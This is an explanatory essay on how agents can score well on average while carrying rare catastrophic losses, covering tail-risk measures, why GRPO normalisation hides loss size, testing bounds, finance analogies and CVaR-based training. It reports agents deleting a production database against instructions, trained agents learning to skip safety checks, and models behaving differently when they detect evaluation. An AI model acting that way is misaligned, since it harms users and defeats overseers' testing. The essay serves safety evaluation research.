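# Detecting hidden tail-risk strategies in agents that score well on average

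## What a hidden tail-risk strategy is

A hidden tail-risk strategy is a repeated way of acting that scores well on average but carries a small chance of a very large loss. Ordinary scores do not show this risk. The idea comes from finance, where economists used it to describe fund managers. It applies equally to artificial agents, which are programs that act in an environment such as a game, a simulated road, or a company's database. Developers usually compare these agents by their average scores.

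Many agents learn by reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions and receives a number called a reward, and a training algorithm adjusts its policy so that it collects more reward. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, and is usually a neural network. Other agents use a language model, which reads the situation as text and writes the next step, such as a command or a purchase order. An episode is one run from start to finish. The field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, gives plays of a game and trips through a maze as examples. The return is the total reward from one episode.

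Developers often measure harm separately, as a cost. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, study simulated robots that incur a cost whenever they break a safety rule, with a budget of 25 per episode. Researchers normally apply such a budget to the average, but Tetteh and Fleming point out that this allows individual episodes to go far over it. A policy with zero cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten has an average cost of 10, well within the budget, even though one episode in ten reaches four times the budget.

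An average can hide a tail-risk strategy because the same policy produces a distribution of returns. Returns vary because the starting position and the environment vary, and because the agent's own choices are often partly random. The tail is the far end of the distribution, where the rare outcomes are.

Raghuram Rajan, then research director of the International Monetary Fund, described the financial version under the heading "Hidden Tail Risk" in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (2005). Insurers and pension funds had begun selling guarantees against companies defaulting on their debts. The seller collects premiums in ordinary times but pays out a large sum on the rare occasions when a company fails. Rajan explains that until then the strategy appears to earn high returns at low risk, which gives managers whose pay depends on beating other managers a strong incentive to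 use it heavily. An artificial agent isn't paid a bonus and need not be concealing anything. "Hidden" means that the agent's scores leave out the risk, whatever its motives, if it has any.

### Slips and plain incompetence

If a coding agent normally checks for a backup before it deletes a file but one day fails to, it has made a slip. Language-model agents slip often. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran each task five times, with the deliberate randomness in the models' output turned off where the settings allowed it, and found that agents able to solve a task often failed it on another try. An agent that never checks, because checking takes time and a backup nearly always exists, is following a strategy. It takes the risk in every episode, including those that end well, in exchange for the time it saves.

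In July 2025 a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. The deletion alone does not show whether the assistant habitually took that kind of risk or simply slipped. Even a long record of returns may not show this, because a steady rate of slips can produce exactly the same numbers as a repeated gamble. Telling them apart requires examining what the agent does in the episodes that go well.

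Incompetence is easier to detect than a hidden tail-risk strategy. An agent that drives badly most days gets a bad average, so nobody needs a special measure of the tail to reject it. Three of the navigation methods that Tetteh and Fleming tested had average costs of 47 to 52, against the budget of 25. Their worst episodes were much worse, but their averages were already enough to reject them.

### Two agents with the same average

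Suppose agent A earns a return of 1.00 in every episode. Agent B earns 1.10 in 999 of every 1,000 episodes and loses 98.90 in the remaining one. Over 1,000 episodes, B's total return is 1,098.90 minus 98.90, or 1,000, so both agents average 1.00.

B's returns are strongly negatively skewed, with almost all of them slightly above the average and one far below it. The usual measure of skew averages the cubed deviations from the mean and divides the result by the cube of the standard deviation. It is zero for a symmetric distribution and about −31.6 for B. But the skew is visible only if the data include the loss. In a hundred episodes without it, B earns 1.10 every time, so it looks as steady as A and has a higher return.

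Risk managers have two standard tools for looking at the tail directly. Value at risk, or VaR, is the outcome at the edge of the worst fraction α of episodes. For α = 1%, B's VaR is the tenth-worst of its thousand returns, which is 1.10. A's is 1.00, so B is the safer agent by this measure. Making B's rare loss bigger would not change its VaR. In *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008) illustrate this weakness with "naked" options, which an investor sells without any offsetting position and which carry a very small chance of an extremely high loss. They also note that VaR is statistically more stable because it ignores the part of the distribution that people estimate worst.

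Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average outcome *within* the worst fraction α. B's worst 1% is ten episodes, one at −98.90 and nine at 1.10, and they average −8.90. In symbols, if q(u) is the return at the edge of the worst fraction u, then

CVaR at α = (1/α) × the integral of q(u) from u = 0 to u = α.

The integral matters when many episodes tie, as B's do. Sarykalin and colleagues show that the correct CVaR counts only as many of the tied episodes as it takes to fill the tail, which for B at 1% is nine. People often describe CVaR as the average of everything at or beyond the VaR, which is 1.10 here. That average includes all thousand of B's episodes and gives 1.00, the same as the plain average. Averaging only the episodes strictly beyond 1.10 includes just the disaster and gives −98.90.

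The table gives the results for both agents, along with two variants of B that lose less or more in the bad episode.

| Agent | Average | VaR, 1% | CVaR, 10% | CVaR, 1% | CVaR, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B, losing 50 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 0.59 | −4.01 | −50.00 |
| B, losing 98.90 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.10 | −8.90 | −98.90 |
| B, losing 500 | 0.60 | 1.10 | −3.91 | −49.01 | −500.00 |

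In the row for the original B, the agent looks mediocre at 10% because CVaR averages its one disaster with 99 ordinary episodes. At 0.1%, CVaR covers only the disaster. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001; Expected Shortfall is another name for CVaR) proves the general rule that shrinking α never makes the measured risk smaller. But a tiny α isn't always practical, because it needs more data. In a test of 100 episodes, CVaR at 10% averages the worst ten, CVaR at 1% is the single worst episode, and CVaR at 0.1% would cover only a tenth of an episode.

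Papers also define α differently. Some use it for the size of the bad tail, and others for the share of outcomes outside that tail. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999), which gave a practical way to minimise the measure, uses levels of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. Its 0.99 level refers to the worst 1% of outcomes, which is α = 1% under the first definition.

The choice of tail measure can change how agents rank. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) compares agents that defend a computer network, and calls an episode catastrophic when the average alert level passes a set threshold. Among three designs trained without cost limits, the one with the best CVaR at 10%, the average over the worst tenth of episodes (−5,864, against −6,108 and −6,226), also had the highest rate of catastrophic episodes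 (3.5%, against 1.0% and 1.5%). The two lower rates amount to one episode in 100 and three in 200, so the exact ordering is uncertain, but a good CVaR did not rule out catastrophes.

### Wrong summary, too few episodes, missing conditions

The version of B that loses 50 has a true average of about 1.05, which is better than A's, and more testing will only confirm this. B is the better choice for an operator who can absorb a loss of 50 and plans to run the agent a million times. If the 50 stands for a bankruptcy or a dead pedestrian, B is not the better choice, and the average is the wrong summary no matter how much data the evaluator collects. The evaluator has to score something else, such as CVaR at a small α or the probability of a defined failure.

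Agent benchmarks have a crude form of this problem because most report only the share of tasks completed. Rabanser and colleagues note that this figure does not distinguish a formatting error from a deleted file. They also exclude safety from their overall reliability score, so that an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% does not get a high score just because the harm is rare.

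With a loss of 500, B's true average is about 0.60, which would be a good reason to reject it if evaluators knew the figure. But a test of 100 episodes has roughly a 90% chance of containing no loss, and the measured average is then 1.10. CVaR over the worst tenth of those episodes is also 1.10, because all the returns are identical. The test needs either more episodes or a way to reach the rare losing episodes sooner. The number of episodes needed can be calculated with simple probability.

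*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) shows that an ordinary test sample can miss a large difference in how two policies perform in extreme outcomes. Both policies were for hedging, which means trading to offset possible losses on a financial position. On a general test sample, their average errors were almost indistinguishable and their worst-error statistics were similar. On a second sample, from the same market process but limited to extreme outcomes, one policy's average error was 17.49 and the other's was 10.03. According to the paper, this should not be read as an equal cut in overall risk, because the second sample contains only extreme outcomes.

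Both remedies assume that the loss can happen during the test. Suppose instead that B loses whenever a particular sensor fails, and that the sensor never fails in the simulator. Each of a million episodes will then return 1.10, and every summary of them, including CVaR, will look excellent. The loss can be detected only if the test is changed to include the sensor failure.

Rajan's financial cases are of this kind. In 1994 several American money market funds, supposedly almost riskless, came close to losing their investors' principal when the Federal Reserve raised interest rates rapidly. They had been using risky derivatives to raise their returns. Between 1990 and 1997, hedge funds that bet on small price gaps between bonds lost an average of 2.58% in their worst month. They lost 6.45% in September 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt, and another 6.09% in October. Eight years of monthly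 results had been a poor guide to losses of this size, and eight more calm years would not have helped.

Benchmarks for AI agents often use the same database layout and tools every time, while the systems that deployed agents work with keep changing. Benchmarks may also miss risks that appear only when an agent is not being tested. Some models can now distinguish evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour to suit, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the announcement of the report. If an agent gambles only when it detects no evaluation, a longer evaluation of the same sort will never catch it.

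### What different evidence can answer

Theory can establish how much a given score could reveal even in principle. Measuring the worst episodes of trained agents shows how bad the tail is under the conditions tested. A stress test seeks out or creates conditions in which the agent may fail. It can prove that a failure is possible, but by itself it does not show how often one will occur. Rare-event estimates supply that frequency for a stated distribution of inputs. Inspecting the strategy shows the agent's exposure, which is what it would lose if a stated condition occurred, whether or not that condition ever has. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, give an example from options trading by language-model agents. A trade that can lose at most $400 per contract can lose $9,900 once the agent drops the half that protects it, yet it then looks better by win rate.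 The larger exposure is visible in the order before any money is lost. Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers*, similarly concluded that postponing bonuses or clawing them back does not stop human managers from gaming their pay unless their positions and strategies are visible too. With a neural network, one can also look inside the policy for signs of a dangerous response that no test has yet triggered. Records of deployed agents show what has gone wrong in conditions that no tester chose, but they seldom include how many uneventful runs came before.

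## Theory: why scores reward rare large losses and cannot reveal them

Reinforcement learning usually aims to maximize expected return, which is the average return over every episode a policy could produce, weighted by how likely each episode is. This objective does not depend on how returns are spread around the average. A policy that gains a little in almost every episode and loses heavily in a few comes out ahead whenever the small gains add up to more than the losses. Training will then move towards that policy even if the algorithm is working correctly.

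*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route leads through a crowd and needs only 10 steps, but on average one trip in 100 ends with a person in the crowd wrecking the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route has the higher average score, about 89 points per trip compared with 80, but a robot that always takes it will almost certainly be destroyed eventually.

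Which route scores higher depends on how many trips make up an episode. If a destroyed robot earns nothing more, the expected total from n trips is 8,910 × (1 − 0.99^n) on the direct route and 80n on the safe route. The direct route has the higher total for up to 22 trips, and the safe route for 23 or more. Scores from a simulator that supplies a new robot after every trip don't show this reversal, because destruction then loses 90 points instead of all the robot's future earnings.

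An average can also hide frequent losses behind rare large gains. In a coin-toss game that Baumann and colleagues describe, a player wins 50% of the stake on heads and loses 40% on tails. Staking everything raises expected wealth by 5% a round. But one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so nearly every player goes broke while a few very lucky ones raise the average. Agents trained on this game with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, staked more cautiously but still ended with less than they started with. Their returns are skewed in the opposite direction from those of a hidden tail-risk strategy, but both problems come from judging a strategy by its average return.

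### How training loses sight of the loss

A training algorithm has to estimate the expected return from batches of sampled episodes. The version of agent B that usually earns 1.10 but loses 500 once in 1,000 episodes has a true average of 0.60, compared with 1.00 for agent A. But a batch of 32 episodes of B contains no loss about 97% of the time, and in each of those batches B looks better than A by 0.10. The rare batch with the loss produces a much larger update in the opposite direction, and over enough batches the updates average out correctly. A short training run may end before that happens, since 500 episodes of B miss the loss 61% of the time.

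The correction also relies on the loss keeping its full size. Developers often clip rewards, which means replacing any value beyond a limit with the limit itself, because a single extreme number can destabilise training. With a floor of −5, B's loss of 500 counts as a loss of 5, and its apparent average becomes

0.999 × 1.10 − 0.001 × 5 = 1.09.

B now beats A. More training data won't fix this, because B's clipped average really is higher. Any floor above −98.90 also puts B ahead.

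Language-model training has a less obvious version of the problem. Developers often use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, in which the model attempts the same task G times. Each attempt then receives a weight:

weight = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

The update makes attempts with positive weights more likely and attempts with negative weights less likely.

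Suppose G − 1 attempts earn the same reward and one earns L less. The group average is then L/G below the common reward. The bad attempt lies L(G − 1)/G below the average, and each of the others lies L/G above it. Squaring these deviations and averaging them gives L²(G − 1)/G², so the standard deviation is L√(G − 1)/G. Dividing by it gives

- bad attempt: −√(G − 1)
- each other attempt: +1/√(G − 1).

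L cancels out, so in a group of 32 the bad attempt has a weight of −5.57 whether it lost 5 points or 5 million. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) gives almost the same ceiling, (n − 1)/√n for n values. The difference comes from a slightly different definition of the standard deviation. *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the general point that rescaling the rewards leaves every weight unchanged in tasks with only two possible rewards.

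Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small gains. Suppose a half-trained policy acts like A in 16 of 32 attempts and like B in the other 16. If no loss occurs, the rewards of 1.00 and 1.10 become weights of −1 and +1. A gain of 0.10 therefore counts almost a fifth as much as a loss of 500, and it occurs in nearly every group. The table shows the total weight on the 16 B-like attempts. A positive total makes B's behaviour more likely.

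| | No loss in the group (98.4% of groups) | One loss in the group (1.6%) | Average over groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the division | +16 | −2.9 | +15.7 |
| Without the division | +0.8 | −250 | −3.2 |

With the division, training moves strongly towards the agent with the lower average. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) describes the same pattern in right-or-wrong tasks. As a model improves, each remaining failure gets a larger negative weight, but failures become so rare that their combined effect shrinks.

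Subtracting the group average does no damage, but dividing by the group's standard deviation does. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares GRPO with Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division, and concludes that the division is what changes the objective. Forecasting models offer some evidence of the harm. Under a logarithmic score, a model that always reports 99% confidence earns slightly more than a careful one when it is right and loses far more when it is wrong, much as B does. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found that the division shrinks the penalty for overconfident mistakes, which pushes models towards overconfidence. Without the division, the estimates were approximately unbiased. *AlphaBet* (2026), a system that trains language models to forecast events, omits the division because it distorts the probabilities that a model learns to report.

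### Agents that learned to skip the check

Few published experiments show a trained agent acquiring a tail-risk strategy. In the clearest, *TAP*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained three small language models to carry out ordinary office and computing tasks. Some tasks contained a hidden hazard, such as a file pattern that matched more files than the user intended, or a name that pointed to the live system instead of a test copy. The agent could check first, for slightly less reward, or act directly, usually without consequence.

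The table shows the percentage of hazardous episodes in which each agent caused harm on SafeTask, the researchers' own benchmark, and on CAPE-Bench, an adapted public benchmark. In one SafeTask test, the researchers also multiplied all negative rewards by eight.

| Model | SafeTask, before training | SafeTask, after GRPO | SafeTask, GRPO with 8× penalty | CAPE-Bench, before | CAPE-Bench, after GRPO |
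|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.6 | 99.7 | 94.3 | 31.2 | 86.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 84.8 | 99.3 | 94.8 | 34.4 | 86.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78.9 | 99.0 | 95.9 | 50.6 | 98.6 |

The CAPE-Bench columns are more informative, because the untrained models were already careless on SafeTask. Over the same training, Qwen3-8B's completion rate on hazard-free CAPE-Bench tasks rose from 64.8% to 85.9%, so anyone who looked only at completed tasks would have seen a clear improvement.

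Dong and colleagues designed SafeTask to make shortcuts tempting. They kept a task only if acting directly earned between 0.03 and 0.30 more on average than the best safe approach, and for two of the three models the user's message also asked for as few tool calls as possible. Because of this design, the experiment can't show how often shortcuts earn more on average in real work, but it does show that agents will find them when they do.

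The hazards weren't very rare either. They appeared in 12.4% of SafeTask episodes, with a median of 8% across tasks. At 8%, only about 7% of groups of 32 attempts would contain no hazard, so the agents had plenty of chances to learn from the harm.

The median penalty for a catastrophe was 0.70. The experiment's larger penalty multiplied this by eight, which lowers the average reward for acting directly by about 7 × 0.70 × 0.08 = 0.39. That is more than the largest advantage the designers allowed. In a typical task, checking should therefore have earned the higher average reward, yet the agents still caused harm in about 95% of hazardous episodes. We would expect roughly this result if the size of the loss cancels out. Dong and colleagues add that in a group where something goes wrong, the careful attempts still rank just below the shortcuts that happened to succeed.

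Normalisation may be only part of the explanation. The untrained agents avoided harm in only 8–21% of hazardous SafeTask episodes, so training had few careful attempts to reinforce. Each GRPO result also comes from a single training run (40 steps on SafeTask and 20 on CAPE-Bench).

### A fund that sold insurance against crashes

This problem has a longer history in finance, because investors also use past returns to choose between strategies they can't see. Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, calculated how a hypothetical fund called Capital Decimation Partners would have performed at actual market prices from January 1992 to December 1999. The fund's only strategy was to sell put options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

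A put option gives its buyer the right to sell at a fixed price on or before a set date. The buyer pays a premium, as with insurance, and the seller pays out if the market ends up below the fixed price. Lo's fund sold puts with a fixed price about 7% below the index's level at the time, so it paid out only if the index fell by more than that.

The fund's record looked superb. It returned an average of 3.7% a month, against 1.4% for the index, and a total of 2,721% over the eight years, against 367%. It lost money in six of the 96 months, while the index lost money in 36. Its Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above a safe interest rate divided by the standard deviation of returns, was 1.94, about twice the index's 0.98.

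In its first trade, in December 1991, the fund used its $10 million of capital to sell 2,300 put contracts with a strike price of 360, when the index was at 387. A month later it had made $805,000. If the index had fallen by about 19% before the options expired, the payout would have used up the premiums and the whole $10 million.

The record did contain a warning in August and September 1998, when the fund lost 18.3% and then 16.2%, or 32% in all, while the index fell 14%. The fund then gained 27.0% in October and 22.8% in November and finished the year up 87.3%, so an investor who checked only once a year would have seen nothing wrong.

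### The best Sharpe ratio has a fat left tail

Lo's fund scored well on the Sharpe ratio, which is supposed to account for risk. *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) proved that this was not a coincidence. It examines which strategy achieves the highest possible Sharpe ratio when a manager has no skill but can trade options freely.

The proof fixes the average return above the safe rate, m, and finds the strategy that reaches it with the least variance. Let pᵢ be the true probability of some market outcome i. Let qᵢ be the price today, adjusted for interest, of a contract that pays 1 if that outcome happens. If S is the highest attainable Sharpe ratio, the best strategy earns

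m + (m/S²) × (1 − qᵢ/pᵢ)

above the safe rate in outcome i.

The strategy's return depends on the ratio qᵢ/pᵢ. Investors will pay more than the fair odds for money that arrives in a crash, so the ratio is above 1 in bad markets. In the standard model of share prices, the ratio keeps rising as the crash gets worse, so the strategy's losses keep growing. In good markets the ratio falls towards zero, and the return can never exceed m + m/S². The strategy therefore produces a long run of modest gains, but its returns have a fat left tail.

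Goetzmann and colleagues consider an index with an expected return of 15% and a volatility of 15%, when the safe rate is 5%. The strategy that maximizes the yearly Sharpe ratio raises it from 0.63 to 0.75 and changes the skewness from +0.46 to −2.66. Selling just one kind of call option, which gives away the gains above a fixed price, raises the ratio to 0.73.

Giving away gains helps the Sharpe ratio because the standard deviation counts unexpectedly high returns as risk. In the paper's example, an analyst can always tell which half of the companies in an industry will do better. The analyst would never have a losing year, but the Sharpe ratio over 1981–1999 would have been only 4.26 because the gains varied in size.

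The fat tail depends on how the market behaves. If index returns follow a log-Laplace distribution, qᵢ/pᵢ stops rising beyond a certain point, and the best strategy cuts off both tails. When the best strategy does have a fat tail, it maximises the true, long-run Sharpe ratio, so a longer record does not remove the incentive. The Sharpe ratio can therefore reward rare large losses even though it penalises variability.

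### Picking the best of many

Investors usually compare many funds and pick the best, which adds a further bias. Lo calculated the best fund's expected Sharpe ratio when no fund has any skill and each measured ratio is pure noise around zero. It is 1.16 for the best of five funds, 1.54 for the best of ten, and 2.04 for the best of thirty, which is slightly above the put-selling fund's ratio. The best fund's ratio also varies less as the number of funds grows, which makes it look more dependable.

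Developers do something similar when they train several versions of an agent and release the one with the highest score. Lo's table assumes ordinary, symmetric noise, and hidden tail risk makes the problem worse. Suppose a developer tests 19 copies of agent A and one copy of the version of agent B that loses 500, for 100 episodes each. B has a 90% chance of avoiding the loss, in which case it gets the highest score.

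B has a 90% chance of passing a second test on fresh episodes, so retesting, the usual remedy for a lucky winner, is unlikely to expose it. Retesting works well against ordinary noise because an agent that won by luck is seldom as lucky again.

### Copying a skilled record with fair bets

Foster and Young (2007) showed in *The Hedge Fund Game* how easily an unskilled manager can produce the record of a skilled one. Suppose the manager starts with 100 and wants to show growth of 10% a year above the market. The manager chooses an event with a probability of 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9%, and sells options that together pay out 110 if it happens. The fair price for these options is 10, so the fund now holds 110, exactly enough to cover them. If the event doesn't happen, the fund keeps the 110 and reports a gain of 10%. If it does happen, the fund pays out everything it has.

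On average the fund ends the year with 110/1.1 = 100, so the bet is fair and the manager has added no value. But the fund avoids ruin each year with probability 1/1.1. Its chance of avoiding ruin for five years is 1.1^−5, or about 62%, falling to 39% over ten years and 15% over twenty. If the manager aims for a gain of 3% a year instead, the ten-year figure is 74%. Daily instead of annual reporting doesn't help investors, because the manager can split the bet into 365 smaller ones with the same total chance of ruin.

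A better pay contract would not keep such managers out. Foster and Young considered paying only at the end, requiring managers to invest their own money, and fining them for failure. Fines come closest to working. To see why they fail, let X be the total growth in the record, F the fee for achieving it, and D a deposit that the manager forfeits if the fund collapses.

- A skilled manager could invest D privately and gain D(X − 1), so the contract is worth accepting only if F > D(X − 1).
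- An unskilled manager earns F with probability 1/X and loses D otherwise, so the contract is worth accepting if F/X > D(1 − 1/X).

Multiplying the second inequality by X turns it into the first, so any deposit large enough to deter an unskilled manager who cares only about the average outcome will also deter the skilled one. In the 2010 journal version, Foster and Young state the general result that no pay scheme based only on return histories can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones.

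This result concerns pay and leaves open whether a return history can ever be evidence of skill. Foster and Young write in an abstract of the same paper that some performance measures can't be manipulated. Foster, Stine and Young developed one in *A Markov Test for Alpha* (2011). A fair bet that starts at 1 has an expected value of 1 at all times, so its chance of being worth at least 20 on any given date is at most 1 in 20. A fund that has grown twentyfold after adjusting for the market therefore passes a test for skill at the usual 5% level, no matter how it traded.

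Foster and colleagues applied the new test to an invented fund that added 2% every six months at a matching risk of ruin. Under a conventional t-test, the fund's performance was overwhelmingly significant (t = 17). The new test gave a p-value of 0.14, which most statisticians would not accept as evidence of skill. This robustness requires a long track record, because a fund that grows 10% a year faster than the market needs more than 31 years to outgrow it twentyfold.

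### How many clean episodes are enough

The same kind of limit applies to any test that samples episodes at random. If each episode independently ends in a loss with probability p, the chance that n episodes contain no loss is (1 − p)^n. For agent B, with p = 0.001, this chance is 90% after 100 episodes, 37% after 1,000 and 5% after 3,000.

A test without losses can only put an upper limit on the probability of a loss. If each episode independently produces a loss with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n episodes is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n episodes without a loss, an evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the probability of a loss per episode is below about 3/n. Ruling out a probability above 1% takes about 300 clean episodes, and ruling out a probability above one in a million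 takes about three million.

Dong and colleagues ran 6,032 test episodes per agent on SafeTask. If an agent had passed them all, the bound on its failure rate would have been about 0.05%. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 episodes would still have had a 55% chance of never appearing.

After 3,000 clean episodes, the failure probability could still be as high as 0.1%, which would mean about 1,000 failures over a million deployed episodes. This upper bound limits how often the loss happens but not its size. At 0.1%, a loss of 500 lowers the average return by 0.5, and a loss of 50,000 lowers it by 50. Unless the evaluator knows from some other source how large the loss could be, no number of clean episodes can set a lower limit on the true average.

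Measuring a failure probability takes more data than bounding it. The standard error of the measured frequency is √(p(1 − p)/n). Lo used this formula to calculate that an investor would have to watch a market for 475 years (0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01²) to estimate, with a standard error of one percentage point, the chance of an event that strikes in 5% of years. An investor who saw no such event in 59 years could conclude that its yearly probability is below 5%. For agent B, estimating the failure probability with a standard error of a tenth of its true value takes about 100,000 episodes.

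These figures apply only to plain random testing and to losses that the test conditions can trigger. Importance sampling, which tests dangerous cases more often than they occur and then corrects for the difference, can need far fewer episodes.

### How far the finance results apply to AI agents

An investor sees only one history per fund and has to wait a year for each year of data. A developer can run an agent thousands of times in parallel, so Lo's 475 years become 475 episodes, which might take an afternoon to run. But the extra runs help only if some of them include conditions that could trigger the large loss. Replaying Lo's fund through the 1990s a million times would produce the same excellent record each time, because the crash that ruins it isn't in the data. The evaluator would have to generate other market histories, including some that never happened.

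Evaluators can reset an agent and test it under different conditions, whereas investors cannot rerun 1998 with a deeper crash to see what a particular manager would have done. CAPE-Bench consists of pairs of tasks that are identical except for one hidden fact, which determines whether the requested action is a violation. An evaluator can therefore set the hazard and measure how the agent behaves, without waiting for the hazard to occur by chance.

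Foster and Young's argument about pay applies less well to agents. It relies on managers being free to turn down a contract and go back to their private investments, and an agent has none. A developer can therefore set a penalty of any size for a catastrophe without driving good agents away. But the penalty affects training only if the catastrophe occurs in the sampled episodes, and even then clipping or normalisation can erase the penalty's size.

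The copying argument applies to AI agents in part. It doesn't require dishonesty, since Foster and Young point out that managers who sincerely believe in their skill have the same reasons to take these bets, and investors suffer either way. The argument does require a supply of suitable bets. Options markets offer almost any combination of small gain and rare ruinous loss at close to a fair price, so a manager can copy any record. Most environments for AI agents are more restrictive. A coding agent can save time by skipping a backup, but there may be no gamble that lets it imitate a much better programmer. How much hidden risk an agent can take on depends on the shortcuts its environment offers.

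Developers can also inspect an agent's internals, whereas hedge funds keep their strategies secret. But a neural network's weights are harder to read than a list of share trades, and Lo gives an example in which even full disclosure of positions might not reveal the risk. A second imaginary fund, Capital Decimation Partners II, holds 500 ordinary stocks and reports every position. It owned 7,057 shares of one stock when the price was $40 and 33,013 three weeks later, when the price had dropped to $36.50, then sold as the price recovered. These trades reproduce, step by step, the payoff from having sold a put option on ten million shares at a fixed price of $25. An investor could read the whole list of positions without noticing this, because the trades look like a sensible habit of buying low and selling high.

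## Training methods that count the worst outcomes

If the average return leads training towards rare large losses, one remedy is to train on a measure of the tail. Researchers mostly use CVaR, the average over the worst fraction α of episodes. It is an awkward training target in that form, because the episodes that count as worst change whenever the policy changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula avoids this by turning CVaR into a maximum. For a return Z,

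CVaR_α(Z) = max over b of { b − E[(b − Z)⁺]/α }.

Here b is a trial threshold and E is the average over episodes. The shortfall (b − Z)⁺ is the amount by which a return falls below b, or zero if it doesn't. Raising b by one point adds a point to the first term, but also to the shortfall of every episode below b, and dividing by α magnifies that penalty. When returns vary continuously, the two effects balance when exactly a fraction α of episodes lies below b, so the best b is the VaR.

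For agent B at α = 1%, with b = 1.10, only the disaster scores below the threshold. It falls 100 points short and happens once in 1,000 episodes, so the average shortfall is 0.1. Dividing this by α gives 10, and subtracting 10 from b gives −8.90, the same as the average of B's worst ten episodes in 1,000. Other thresholds give lower values, such as −9.89 at b = 0 and −18.80 at b = 1.20.

Dividing by α also partly offsets the effect of clipping rewards. With a floor of −5, B's average was 1.09, higher than A's 1.00. B's clipped CVaR at 1% is 1.10 − (0.001 × 6.10)/0.01 = 0.49, so A ranks higher. At 10%, B's clipped CVaR is 1.04, and B ranks higher again.

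### Learning from the worst episodes

An ordinary policy gradient runs a batch of episodes, then adjusts the policy so that actions from high-return episodes become more likely and actions from low-return episodes less likely. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived a version for CVaR:

1. Run N episodes with the current policy and sort them by return.
2. Take the return ranked αN from the bottom as the estimate of the VaR, v.
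3. Discard every episode with a return above v.
4. Give each remaining episode the weight (R − v)/(αN), where R is its return.
5. Multiply each weight by the change in the policy's parameters that would make that episode's actions more likely, and add up the results.

The weights are negative or zero, so the update makes the actions in bad episodes less likely, in proportion to how far each return fell below v. In a batch of 1,000 episodes of B with one disaster, v is 1.10 at α = 1%. The disaster gets a weight of −100/10 = −10, and the other nine episodes in the tail get zero. Unlike in GRPO, the update depends on the size of the loss.

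In an ordinary policy gradient, subtracting any constant from the returns leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The CVaR version must subtract the VaR specifically, because changing the policy also moves the edge of the tail. Tamar and colleagues give an example in which applying the ordinary method to the worst episodes without subtracting the VaR produces an arbitrarily large error.

They tested their method on Tetris, with scores of 1, 4, 8 and 16 for clearing one to four lines at once. This scoring rewards players who leave a deep, narrow gap and wait for the piece that fills it, at the risk of the stack growing too high. With α = 5% and 1,000 games per update, the CVaR-trained player had a lower average score than a conventionally trained one but did better in its worst games. The two policies differed most in that the CVaR-trained player avoided such gaps more strongly.

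### Putting a limit on the tail

A developer may prefer to keep the average as the goal and limit only the tail. In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) do this by requiring that the CVaR of an episode's cost stay below a limit β. Higher costs are worse, so the CVaR formula becomes the minimum, over b, of b + E[(cost − b)⁺]/α.

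The policy described earlier, with a cost of zero in 90 of 100 episodes and 100 in the other ten, has an average cost of 10, well within the budget of 25. Its CVaR is 100 at α = 10% and 50 at α = 20%, so a CVaR limit of 25 at either level would rule it out.

The algorithm enforces the limit through a multiplier, λ, which acts as a price on exceeding it. After each batch of episodes, it makes three adjustments:

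- It raises b if more than a fraction α of episodes cost at least b, and lowers b if fewer do. This keeps b close to the VaR.
- It changes the policy to reduce the main objective, which Chow and colleagues also write as a cost, plus λ/α times the average excess over b.
- It raises λ if the estimated CVaR is above β, and lowers λ if it is below.

The threshold b changes fastest and λ slowest, so b can keep up with the policy while the policy adapts to a nearly fixed λ. Chow and colleagues prove that the process converges to a locally optimal policy, meaning one that small changes can't improve. A drawback of separate speeds, which Tamar and colleagues point out for an earlier algorithm with three learning rates, is that the slowest rate determines how soon the whole process converges.

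### Critics that predict the whole distribution

Many algorithms train a second network, called a critic, which predicts the return still to come from each situation. An ordinary critic predicts the average return, while a distributional critic predicts several quantiles, such as the returns that mark off the worst 5%, 15% and 25% of outcomes.

Quantile regression learns each quantile from an asymmetric penalty. For the 5% quantile, each point of overestimation adds 0.95 to the penalty and each point of underestimation adds 0.05. The average penalty is smallest when 5% of outcomes fall below the prediction. Averaging the predictions for levels below α then gives an estimate of CVaR.

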